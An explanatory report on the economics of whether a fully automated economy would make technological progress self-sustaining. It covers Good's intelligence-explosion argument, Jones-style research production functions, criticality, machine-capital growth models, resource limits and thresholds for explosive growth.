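# Whether a Fully Automated Economy Would Make Technological Progress Self-Sustaining

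## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Technological progress is the growth of knowledge that lets the same workers and machines produce more. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, by the economist Charles Jones (2021), attributes such lasting growth to a steady flow of new ideas, which people have to find. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that once AI agents and robots can do every kind of work, technology will pass a critical point and go on improving itself without human labour, perhaps faster and faster.

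In a fully automated economy, robots would drill copper ore, and driverless trucks would carry it to a smelter that runs without a crew. Other robots would wind the copper into motors and etch computer chips. Software agents would set prices, order parts and decide which mine to open next. In laboratories, AI agents would propose experiments and robots would carry them out. If one of these agents designed a motor that wastes less power, new drills and trucks would use it, the mines would produce more metal with the same power, and some of that metal would go into computers that run more research agents. This is a feedback loop, a chain in which an output is used as an input to produce more of that output.

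In this report, full automation means that machines can do every task in production and research, at every occupational level, at no greater cost than people. An economy can meet this definition even if people still do some of the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same distinction for research, where people might keep jobs that machines could do, because firms adopt new methods slowly or regulation hinders automation.

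The claim about such an economy has three readings, which differ a good deal in strength.

- Progress continues without people. Technology might improve by 4% this year, 3% next year and 2% the year after, and still never stop.
- The growth rate does not fall. Technology improves by 4% every year, with no growth in any outside input such as human labour.
- The growth rate rises. A 4% year leads to a 5% year and then to a 7% year, again with no outside help. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

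Explosive growth is an extreme form of acceleration in which the modelled quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Writers on AI often confuse these meanings. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution AI makes to its own development, some only for growth faster than exponential, and some only for development that needs no people.

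A feedback loop alone does not determine whether growth slows, stays steady or accelerates. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) illustrates this with an economy that turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of the output, 2 units, so its inputs grow by 1%. Later it has 400 units of input. If output has doubled to 40, inputs still grow by 1%. With the same feedback loop, inputs would grow by 0.75% if output were only 30, and by 1.25% if it were 50.

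### Good's argument and its hidden premise

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the claim as early as 1959. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would hand all problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. His better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most authors date to 1965, the volume's copyright year. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

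The argument needs the design step to repeat, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out: the first machine builds a second, the second a third, and so on. Repetition is still not enough. Suppose that the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the fourth 2.5% better than the third, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better successor, just as Good supposed, yet none will ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Good's conclusion requires a further premise, that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. A more capable designer has to gain at least as much from its added ability as it loses because the remaining problems are harder. (Pace matters too: the growth rate per year also depends on the generation time, the time an improvement takes to go once round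 the loop.)

Cunningham and colleagues reject the word "unquestionably" because the explosion may not arrive if ideas become harder to find or some input becomes a bottleneck. Recent statements of the argument are more guarded. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems. It also describes two frictions, limited computing power for experiments and limited data for training. Past technologies have had loops too. For example, better chips run better tools for designing chips.

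### Why human researchers limit growth

Economists can state Good's hidden premise as a condition on an equation. A production function gives the output for each combination of inputs. In the simplest one that Jones uses, output equals A^σ × L, where A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers and σ (sigma) is a positive number. Doubling the workers doubles output, because a second, identical factory makes as much as the first. If technology also improves, output more than doubles, because both factories can use the same blueprint at once.

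The exponents in such a formula are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. With σ = 0.5, technology that is 1% better yields about 0.5% more output.

Ideas have a production function of their own. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed the version from which several recent models of automated research start. In the notation that Ord uses, it reads:

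dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is how much technology advances per unit of time. L now stands for the number of researchers, and δ (delta) sets how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda), at most 1, allows for crowding, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's results. β (beta) measures diminishing returns to ideas, meaning how quickly advances become harder as technology improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × L^λ × A^(−β).

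If β is above zero and the number of researchers is constant, the growth rate of technology falls towards zero as A rises, though it never reaches zero. Only a growing number of researchers can sustain the rate. If their number grows by n per cent a year, the economy approaches a balanced growth path, on which every quantity grows at a constant rate and technology grows by λn/β per cent a year. With λ = 1, β = 2 and 1% more researchers each year, technology grows by 0.5% a year.

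Jones had an empirical reason for setting β above zero. In Paul Romer's earlier model and similar ones, proportional improvements never get harder, so a growing number of researchers should have kept raising the growth rate during the twentieth century. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, recounts that this did not happen.

People limit growth in this model because it takes the population growth rate as given, so higher output does not produce more people. That assumption fits most of history poorly, because better farming fed more people, some of whom thought of further improvements to farming. Davidson and colleagues note that the human population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. In rich countries today, higher income does not lead to larger families, so higher output no longer produces more people to come up with ideas.

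Machines could restore the feedback from output to research. An economy cannot manufacture more researchers, but it can use its output to build more computers and robots. If these do research as well as people do, L rises with output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) shows that models of the Jones type generally produce explosive growth once an economy can increase its labour by reinvesting its output.

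Software offers a shorter route, which Ord sets out in two lines of algebra. Assume that AI systems do all the research. Their labour then equals the amount of computing power C times the efficiency A with which they use it, so L = C × A, and a better algorithm lets the same computers run more researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Technology now enlarges the research workforce, which adds λ to the exponent, and uses up the easy discoveries, which subtracts β. If computing power stays constant, the course of growth depends on the whole exponent, p = 1 + λ − β. Ord adds that A measures efficiency here, so the model describes an explosion of labour. Machines that also became more intelligent might do better than the model predicts.

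### Slowing, constant and explosive growth

Without the constants, the equation is dA/dt = A^p. Every path in the table starts at A = 1. The table shows the level of technology, with its growth rate per unit of time in brackets. The unit could be a year or a decade.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| 1 | 2.25 (67%) | 2.72 (100%) | 4 (200%) |
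| 1.5 | 3.06 (57%) | 4.48 (100%) | 16 (400%) |
| 1.9 | 3.80 (51%) | 6.69 (100%) | 400 (2,000%) |
| 4 | 9 (33%) | 54.6 (100%) | no value |

With p = 0.5, technology keeps advancing forever without people, but its growth rate keeps falling. By time 10, technology has reached 36 and its growth rate has dropped to 17%. With p = 1, the growth rate is constant, and technology doubles every 0.69 units of time.

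On the path with p = 1.5, the first doubling takes 0.59 units of time, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. Because the intervals shrink by the same proportion each time, infinitely many doublings fit into 2 units, and the curve goes to infinity as time approaches 2. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He compares it to singularities in physics, which mark where a model must break down and some force it left out must take over.

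Growth can accelerate without becoming explosive. If dA/dt equals A × log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, yet A remains finite at every date. Ord uses this case to show that the usual equation leaves out a possibility. When a modeller can vary only the exponent p, any acceleration makes A infinite in finite time, but that result comes from the choice of formula.

The exponent p exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, that is, when λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the returns to research, r, which is the percentage by which a lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually raises the level of technology. The extra effort makes technology grow faster at first. But each advance gets harder as technology improves, so the growth rate drifts back to where it was. By then, technology is λ/β per cent above the level it would otherwise have reached.

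Cunningham and colleagues show how to estimate r from past data. On a balanced growth path, it equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If a field improved by 6% a year while its research effort grew by 4% a year, r would be 1.5. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional inference that automating research should set off an explosion where algorithms have improved faster than research inputs grew. This inference assumes that machine researchers will face the same crowding and diminishing returns as the human researchers in the past data.

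### Criticality and full automation

Criticality is the point at which one round of improvement causes just enough further improvement to keep the growth rate from falling; above it the growth rate rises. In the equation above it lies at p = 1, which is the same as r = 1. Cunningham and colleagues state the test in a form that covers longer chains. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and growth accelerates when the strengths of all the loops by which technology acts on its own advance add up to more than 1. Here the direct effect of technology on research contributes 1 − β and the loop through AI labour contributes λ, so the sum is again p. (An economy with many fields of research needs a test that takes in the links between them.)

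The word comes from nuclear physics. A splitting nucleus releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. If each split causes exactly one more on average, the reaction continues at a constant rate. Epidemiologists apply the same test to the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines such a number for AI research as the gain divided by the hardening. The gain is how much a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, after losses in checking, testing and deployment. The hardening is the rate at which research productivity falls as the field advances. With machine researchers in Jones's equation, the gain is λ and the hardening is β, so Burtsev's number equals r.

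Technological progress differs from epidemics and nuclear chain reactions in two ways. First, an epidemic with a reproduction number below 1 dies out, whereas technology below criticality keeps improving, but at a falling rate. Second, the reproduction number changes as technology advances. The hundredth generation of neutrons splits uranium as readily as the first, but researchers seeking the hundredth improvement to a technology face problems that the first ninety-nine left unsolved. Epidemics are somewhat closer to research in this respect, since immunity lowers the reproduction number as a disease spreads. In research the number can also rise, for instance when machines take over a step where people had been delaying results.

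In one version of his model, Burtsev places the limit of the current research approach at 1 and sets the hardening to 2 divided by the remaining distance. If the gain stays at 5, the reproduction number falls from 2.5 at the start to 1.25 halfway to the limit and 0.5 at four fifths of the way, so the acceleration ends well before progress does. A major scientific advance could raise the limit and start another acceleration.

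Full automation of research and criticality can therefore each happen without the other. Suppose that in a field where λ = 1 and β = 2, so that r is 0.5, machines replace the researchers and multiply research labour tenfold overnight. The growth rate jumps tenfold, then falls in inverse proportion to the level of technology. Once technology has improved tenfold, growth is back at its old rate and still slowing. The field was below criticality throughout, even during the speed-up. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economics of systems that can do essentially all work, similarly conclude that automating research alone might not transform growth, while automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically.

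Criticality can also come before full autonomy. Burtsev counts people as part of the research system, so a laboratory with many people could pass the threshold if it checked and adopted its AI systems' work efficiently. A fully autonomous laboratory could fall short if too many of its results failed evaluation. Several organisations might also cross the threshold together by sharing improvements, even if each would stay below it alone.

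The speed of progress also does not show whether a system is above the threshold. In Burtsev's basic model, more money, computing power or staff makes research faster without changing the reproduction number, because these inputs scale the gain and the hardening equally. A system just above the threshold accelerates so gently at first that its progress looks ordinary. Test scores can therefore rise steeply on either side of the threshold, and Burtsev concludes that determining which side a system is on requires estimates of gain and hardening over several rounds of development.

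## An economy in which machines make all goods, including machines

An automated economy could grow even if nobody had another new idea, by building more machines from existing designs.

### Machines beside a fixed workforce

Economists use "capital" to mean machines, buildings and other equipment that people have already produced. If a workshop with ten workers keeps buying lathes, the first ten each give a worker something to operate, but the twentieth stands idle most of the day. Doubling both the lathes and the workers would double output, but when only lathes are added, each one adds less than the one before.

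The same happens in a whole economy. Let yearly output be Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is the workforce, which stays at 1. People invest 30% of output in new machines, and 7% of the machines wear out each year.

| Machines (K) | Yearly output (Y) | Output per machine | Growth of the machine stock per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 12% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.40 | 5% |
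| 8 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.5% |
| 8.9 | 2.07 | 0.23 | 0% |

At 8.9 machines, all the saving goes into replacing worn-out ones and growth stops. Only better technology, more workers or more saving can restart it.

Now suppose that machines can do the workers' jobs as well. New investment then adds operators along with the equipment they operate, so twice as many machines make twice as much. Output becomes Y = bK, where b is output per unit of capital and no longer falls as K rises. Each year saving adds s × b × K to the machine stock, where s is the saving rate, and wear removes δ × K. (Here δ stands for depreciation, the share of machines that wears out in a year.) Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

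growth = s·b − δ

With s = 0.3 and δ = 0.07, an economy with b = 1 grows by 23% a year and doubles in a little over three years. With b = 0.25, it grows by 0.5% a year and takes 139 years to double. These rates are constant, whereas in the table growth only passed through them as it fell to zero. At b = 0.2, the economy would shrink by 1% a year even though machines did all the work. Self-sustaining growth can therefore be much slower than the growth rich countries have achieved with human workers.

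*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes b as the number of machines that a machine can build per year. The value of b depends heavily on the price of robots. In one of the paper's models, an economy divides its capital between ordinary equipment and robots that do workers' jobs. With the production function from the table, if robots able to replace the whole workforce cost 1 unit of capital, b is 0.53 and growth is 8.9% a year. If they cost 10 units, b drops to 0.11, and machines wear out faster than the robots alone could replace them.

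However, robots don't have to become cheap before firms buy them. As long as technology improves, human labour becomes more valuable and wages rise. If a robot that can do every job exists at any fixed price, wages will eventually exceed the cost of using it. Trammell and Korinek infer that such an economy will probably arrive at some point, whether or not current data show signs of it.

Growth can also continue indefinitely when machines are imperfect substitutes for workers. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcest input limits total output, and most estimates for machines and labour today are at or below 1. When it is above 1, output per machine still falls as machines accumulate, but it levels off above zero. Growth then continues indefinitely if that level is high enough to replace machines as they wear out.

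Rapid growth depends mainly on automating the production of machines, so machines do not have to replace people everywhere. Suppose robots build all the robots and the stock grows by 23% a year, while restaurants and clinics still combine machines with a fixed number of people. If 1% more machines yield a third of a per cent more of these services, the services grow by about 7.7% a year. If people are harder to replace in these services, consumption grows slowly while the number of factories grows quickly. Growth of this kind should appear first in the industries that supply robots and computers. In unpublished work, one of the two economists examined those supply chains and found little sign of it.

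### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek's two conclusions, that automating production would raise growth greatly and that automating research alone might not, rest on different assumptions.

The first conclusion assumes that machines replace labour closely enough, that b is not very low and that people save a reasonable share of their income. If technology also improves at a constant rate for some outside reason, b and the growth rate keep rising, but growth never becomes infinite at a finite date. Starting from b = 1, an improvement of 2% a year would lift growth from 23% to 53% after 35 years. Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, the return on saving rises so steeply that the saving rate cannot fall quickly enough to prevent this acceleration, even as people become richer.

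To model the automation of research alone, Trammell and Korinek assume that the number of human workers still limits production, so output is roughly proportional to A × L, the level of technology times the workforce. Machines replace the researchers, and the number of machines grows with output, so research effort is also proportional to A × L. This is the same feedback as in Ord's software loop. With a constant population, technology's growth rate avoids falling only if r is at least 1. They take r to be about a third, an estimate for the whole US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so growth would still slow down. If the population grew by 1% a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth of technology only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

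This second conclusion is less secure than the first. Returns to research in some fields, such as semiconductors, have been far above a third. Machine researchers might also face weaker diminishing returns than people do, because a laboratory could run many copies of its best one or combine them into a single larger system. But faster research could also weaken the incentive to invent, because a firm profits from a better process only until a rival improves on it. In one model, partly automating research lowers growth for this reason.

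Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if software were as efficient as the human brain. Even if the virtual researchers' progress later slowed, fast growth would follow as long as they had first worked out how to automate production.

When machines do both kinds of work, the two loops reinforce each other. Even with fixed technology, the machine stock would grow exponentially, and research effort would grow with it. That research would improve technology, and each advance would raise b and make the stock grow faster. In the Jones-type model that Trammell and Korinek use, this makes growth explosive however steep the diminishing returns to ideas are, provided that machines contribute something to research and no resource is scarce.

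### Growth at the pace of computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less dramatic result for an economy that has automated nearly everything. In his model, computing power is the input that accumulates. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. For physical work, he counts computing power and energy together, since computers would have to control machinery. He also assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

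Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work also expands or becomes ever more valuable. His examples include energy production, logistics and science. Supplementary work, which he suggests may include hospitality and crafts, can stay at a fixed quantity while the rest of the economy grows.

As computing power grows, firms in the model automate all the bottleneck work. If they left one indispensable task to a fixed number of people, that task would limit output, and moving some computers to it would be profitable. People may keep doing some supplementary work without slowing growth. Once firms have automated the bottlenecks, output is roughly proportional to computing power plus human work, with each worker counted as the computing power it would take to replace them. In the long run, output grows at the same rate as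 computing power, as in Y = bK with computers in place of machines in general. Workers still earn what it would cost to replace them with computers, but their share of total income approaches zero.

Machines would have to expand for a long time before their computing capacity far exceeded that of people. Restrepo estimates that all of today's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and that one human brain can perform 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the lower estimate for the brain, 8 billion brains perform about 80,000 times as many operations as all the computers.

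In an extension of the model, computers also do the scientific work. Technology follows an equation like Jones's with λ = 1, and a constant share of computing power goes to science. If computing power grows at rate g, technology eventually grows at g/β and output at g × (1 + 1/β). With g = 10% and β = 2, technology grows by 5% a year and output by 15%. Growing computing power replaces the growing number of researchers in Jones's original model, so progress can continue at a steady rate even while the human population shrinks. Restrepo adds that explosive growth in output would require explosive growth in computing power.

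Restrepo's result differs from Trammell and Korinek's because he takes the growth rate of computing power, g, as given. In a fully automated economy, machines make the computers. If better technology let the economy build them faster, g would rise as technology improved, and growth would again be explosive. Restrepo's steady growth requires something outside the model to keep g constant. Since computing power is an outside input in his model, his result does not establish that technology can sustain itself without growth in such inputs.

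The supply of computing power might also grow more slowly than he supposes. In *Discussion*, a comment on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point to slowing progress in chips. The price of a microprocessor of a given quality fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Graphics chips, on which most AI systems run, kept improving for longer. Without better chips or algorithms, doubling computing power doubles its cost, and growth has to come from reinvestment at a fixed b. They add that if machines also remained more expensive than people at many tasks, the economy could settle at a point where computing power stopped growing. They urge economists to model the production of computers instead of assuming it.

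### Closing the loop

In the formula Y = bK, K stands for everything the machines need, including robots, chips, power stations, roads and lubricants. To double K, the machines must supply twice as much of every item, which is a demanding condition. Suppose they make every part of a robot except one type of bearing, which a fixed human workforce produces at a rate of 1 million a year. If each robot needs two of these bearings, the economy can build 500,000 robots a year. With 7% of robots wearing out annually, the stock cannot grow beyond about 7.1 million, however productive the robots are. Closing the loop means that machines make every input needed to rebuild the machine stock, or do without those they cannot make.

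In *Self-sufficient AI*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone that would meet this closure condition. An AI population is self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, the AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely with the chips, factories and robots they had.

Cotra describes what this would involve in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. At a minimum, robots would have to repair and eventually replace the power supply, the data centres and one another. In the growth formula, this is the point at which s·b equals δ. To expand, the systems could at first run more copies on the same computers by improving their software. Later they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Over longer periods they would need new science to find substitutes for materials that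 ran short, so although the formula allows growth with fixed technology, a machine economy that grew for long enough would have to keep inventing.

The milestone depends on what equipment is installed as well as on what AI systems are able to do. If AI systems could run a power station but companies still used people to do it, the systems might not be able to build and deploy the necessary robots in time.

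In another post, Planned Obsolescence divides the path into stages by what would happen if the people in a sector disappeared. Without farm workers, today's tractors would sit unused and the harvest would fall to zero.

- Adequacy: machines produce at least something without people, however slowly.
- Parity: removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people.
- Supremacy: output would rise if the people left, because working with them costs more than they contribute.

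Cotra applies each of the three stages to AI research and to AI production, for a total of six milestones. Production covers the whole chain from power plants and factory equipment to chips. Adequacy in production does not guarantee self-sufficiency. If machines on their own could replace only half of what wore out each year, they would be adequate, but the stock of machines would still shrink. Supremacy in production far exceeds what self-sufficiency requires. Cotra's best guess is that AI systems will reach adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within one more year. She expects the production milestones to follow as companies install AI and build enough robots.

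*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* gives two very different forecasts of how soon the loop might close. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

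Part of the dispute is about how far back the supply chain reaches. Making chips requires ores, which have to be transported, and companies have less reason to automate an obscure supplier than a chip factory. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the work of such suppliers, much as general language models learned coding and essay writing at around the same time. Lee expects many jobs to keep a small part that needs a person on site, for example at a mine in Chile.

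Knowledge could be another missing input. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, since much of what the staff knew about particular machines isn't in any book. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI systems on this knowledge. Systems that learn quickly could also rediscover it by trial and error.

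Lee's point about repair matters for growth because a robot that must go back to the factory after a week may be worthless to an expanding machine economy, even if it can do every task. If robots last five years on average, δ is about 0.2, and with a saving rate of 0.3, growth requires b to exceed 0.67. If they last one year, b must exceed 3.3.

Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain and count how many people it still requires. She guesses that it requires tens of millions today. A falling count would show that machines were getting closer to making all goods, including more machines, without people. Cotra and Lee had no such map, so they based their forecasts on judgement about robots and on analogies with earlier technologies.

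### Land, ores and energy in fixed supply

Machines can make more machines but not more land, and the Earth contains a limited amount of ore. Whether these limits matter depends on how much land and ore each additional machine needs and how easily the economy can do without them.

According to Trammell and Korinek, natural resources receive less than 5% of total income, and the share is not noticeably rising. If resources' contribution to output is taken to be 5%, then 1% more machines yield 0.95% more output, and each doubling of the machine stock lowers output per machine by about 3.4%. Without technological progress, growth must eventually stop, at a point that depends on the starting value of b. An economy that starts with b = 1 initially grows 23% a year and stops growing once it has about four trillion times as many machines. One that starts with b = 0.25 initially grows 0.5% a year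 and stops once it has about four times as many.

If technology improves at a constant rate, a fixed supply of land keeps growth from accelerating, but growth is still fast. In the long run, output grows at the rate of technological improvement divided by the resource share. With a resource share of 5%, technology that improves by 1% a year would support growth of 20% a year. With a fixed human workforce, and capital contributing a third of output, the same improvement would support growth of only 1.5% a year.

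This calculation assumes that the economy can always replace resources with machines to some extent. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, it cannot, so output can grow no faster than the supply of the resource, and nearly all income eventually goes to the resource's owners. Thompson and colleagues make this objection to Restrepo's model, in which doubling computing power alone doubles output. They argue that his conclusions hold only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

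Trammell and Korinek consider such a hard limit unlikely in the foreseeable future. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Rare-earth metals occur at low concentrations throughout the crust, and miners could extract them with enough energy. But if output grew 23% a year and energy use rose in step, energy use would match all that sunlight in about 41 years, compared with 1,700 years at 0.5% growth.

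One reply is that machines can enlarge the supply. In an earlier draft of his paper, Restrepo noted that AGI would help to expand other limiting inputs such as land and energy. Another reply is that technology can reduce the amount needed. Halving the copper a motor needs to do the same work is as useful as doubling the copper supply. Studies find that energy is hard to replace within a few years but easier over longer periods. Trammell and Korinek take this to suggest that the resource share has stayed low only because people kept developing technologies that save resources.

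If resources become the bottleneck, output will be proportional to their fixed supply multiplied by how efficiently machines use them. Growth then depends entirely on research into efficiency. Machines do that research, and their number rises with output, so sustained growth again requires r to exceed 1. If it does not, growth eventually slows even though machines do all the production and research. If the number of possible techniques is finite, progress must eventually stop. Resources are such a small share of the economy today that growth could accelerate for a long time before they become the bottleneck.

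## When automated research makes growth accelerate

In the models above, growth is explosive when machines do all production and research and no resource is scarce. Economists have also calculated how much partial automation would be enough. Their lowest threshold for the whole economy is about 13% of the tasks that people now do, but it depends on some strong assumptions.

### Explosions before full automation

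Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. A Type II explosion is explosive growth in the sense used so far. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate also rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date. This happens, for example, when technology improves at a constant rate in an economy with Y = bK.

To produce a Type II explosion, they let machines do all the research while people still make the goods. Output is A × L, and people invest part of it in machines. If K machines do research without crowding each other (λ = 1), technology follows an equation like Jones's:

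dA/dt = K × A^(1−β)

When β is below 1, K and A cannot both grow at the same constant rate. K/A would then stay fixed, but technology's growth rate is K/A × A^(1−β), which would rise with A. Aghion and colleagues show that both growth rates keep rising, fast enough for output to reach infinity at a finite date. If β is above 1, growth slows down. Trammell and Korinek's estimate of r for the whole economy is about a third, which corresponds to a β of about 3, far too high for this kind of explosion.

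Whether machines would face the same β as people depends on why ideas become harder to find. One explanation, the burden of knowledge, is that scientists have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. An AI system that could absorb much more of what is already known might escape this burden. Another explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Aghion and colleagues point out that, in this case, a more capable researcher would still face the same remaining ideas.

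Their third example does not require machines to do all of anything. It builds on a model of automation by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which output is the product of many tasks, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. Machines do some of the tasks and people do the rest. If Φ (phi) is the share of production tasks that machines do, weighted by importance, and Γ (gamma) is their share of research tasks, then:

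Y = A × K^Φ × L^(1−Φ)

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × K^Γ × S^(1−Γ)

S is a fixed number of human researchers. Following a 1% improvement in technology round the loop shows when growth explodes.

1. Output rises by 1%. Since people save a constant share of it, the machine stock eventually rises in proportion, which raises output again by Φ%, then by Φ²%, and so on. The total is 1/(1−Φ)%.
2. The number of machines in research rises by the same percentage, so research effort rises by Γ/(1−Φ)%.
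3. Technology eventually improves by 1/β times that, or Γ/((1−Φ)β)%.

If a 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of more than 1%, each round of improvement is larger than the one before. For example, when machines do half of the tasks in production and half of those in research, and β is 0.5, a 1% improvement leads to a further 2%.

This result holds, but its original proof contained an error. Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, January 2026) presents a second proof, which Jones obtained from the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and considered more elegant.

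Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, turn it into a threshold that an economy crosses as automation advances. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure as the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. A single index marks the most complex task that machines can do at a given time. As the index rises, both Φ and Γ rise, though perhaps not equally, because research may contain more of the complex tasks. Their Proposition 11 states that technology and output reach infinity at a finite date once

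Γ / ((1 − Φ)(1 − θ)) > 1

where 1 − θ is the β of Jones's equation. The proof assumes a constant saving rate, a constant division of machines between production and research, and machines that never wear out. It also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, although most of the paper assumes that tasks are harder to substitute.

The table shows the share of research tasks that machines would have to do at different levels of automation in production.

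| Production tasks done by machines (Φ) | Research tasks needed if r = 1 | Research tasks needed if r = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | more than 100% |
| 70% | 30% | 90% |
| 90% | 10% | 30% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% |

In this kind of model, machines' share of the tasks equals capital's share of income. If capital earns 40% of income, the economy is in the first row. With r at a third, no amount of automation in research alone then makes growth explosive. Diminishing returns matter less further down the table. Korinek and Suh note that with enough automation in production, growth explodes for any finite values of the other parameters.

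The last example from Aghion and colleagues, Good's ultraintelligent machine, divides technology into a cognitive part, which the machine improves by working on itself, and a physical part. The cognitive part can grow to infinity while output stays finite. If physical tasks are essential, output explodes only when the machine's insights also speed up progress in physical technology. Some of that progress may have a fixed limit. Modeling an economy with several technologies therefore requires specifying how each one affects the others.

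### A network of technologies

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several fields of research that improve different technologies. Each technology can make research in other fields more productive.

The simplest case is a single field with a fixed number of human researchers, who cannot use the field's results in their own work. Its progress keeps slowing down, as in Jones's equation.

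Two fields can also form a feedback loop. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let programmers run more tests. Suppose a lasting 1% improvement in chips eventually improves software by 0.5%, and a lasting 1% improvement in software eventually improves chips by 1.5%. A 1% gain in chips then leads to further chip gains of 0.75%, then 0.56%, and the effect dies away. If software's effect on chips were 2.5%, the further gains would be 1.25%, then 1.56%, and growth would accelerate. Neither field helps itself directly in this example, so an analyst who looked at only one would miss the loop.

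A more productive economy can also spend part of its extra income on research. This feedback from output to research is weak while people do all the research, but it becomes much stronger once computers can do some of the work.

Automation determines how strong each of these connections is. If machines do a fraction f of the tasks in a field, 1% more machine labour raises the field's total research effort by f%. Additional machines are therefore useless in a field with no automation (f = 0) and as good as additional scientists in a fully automated one (f = 1).

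With many fields, loops share links, so they cannot be assessed separately. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues measure their combined strength with the spectral radius, a quantity from matrix algebra. The calculation uses a table showing the percentage by which each technology eventually improves when any other improves by 1%. Applying the table to some initial improvement gives the improvements it causes, and applying it again to those gives the next round. After many rounds, the whole set of improvements usually grows or shrinks by about the same factor each time, and that factor is the spectral radius. In the example with 2.5%, it is about 1.12, the square root of 1.25, because the gain of 1.25 takes two steps, from chips to software and back. Growth is explosive when the spectral radius is above 1.

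### The condition for explosive growth

In the version that the four researchers fill in with numbers, all the loops run through one quantity, the amount of work that AI systems can do. This machine labour depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing power a dollar buys, and how many dollars the economy spends on computers. A 1% rise in any of the three gives 1% more machine labour. Because every loop passes through the same point, their strengths simply add up, and growth is explosive when

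fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

Each f is the share of the tasks people now do in one sector that machines take over. The subscripts stand for the production of final goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and the research that raises productivity in the rest of the economy (A). Each r is the returns to research in the corresponding field. α (alpha) is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings and lathes, so 1 − α is the share that goes to labour.

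Each term gives the further percentage rise in machine labour that an initial 1% rise eventually causes through one route. In software research, 1% more machine labour raises research effort by fS%, which eventually makes software fS·rS% more efficient. In hardware research, the same steps eventually raise computing power per dollar by fH·rH%.

The other two routes go through output. More machine labour in production raises output by (1−α)·fY%. Some of the extra output is reinvested in ordinary capital, which multiplies the effect by 1/(1−α), so output rises by fY% in total. Research for the rest of the economy improves general technology by fA·rA%, and the same reinvestment multiplies the effect on output by 1/(1−α). If spending on computers stays at a constant share of output, machine labour rises by the same percentage as output.

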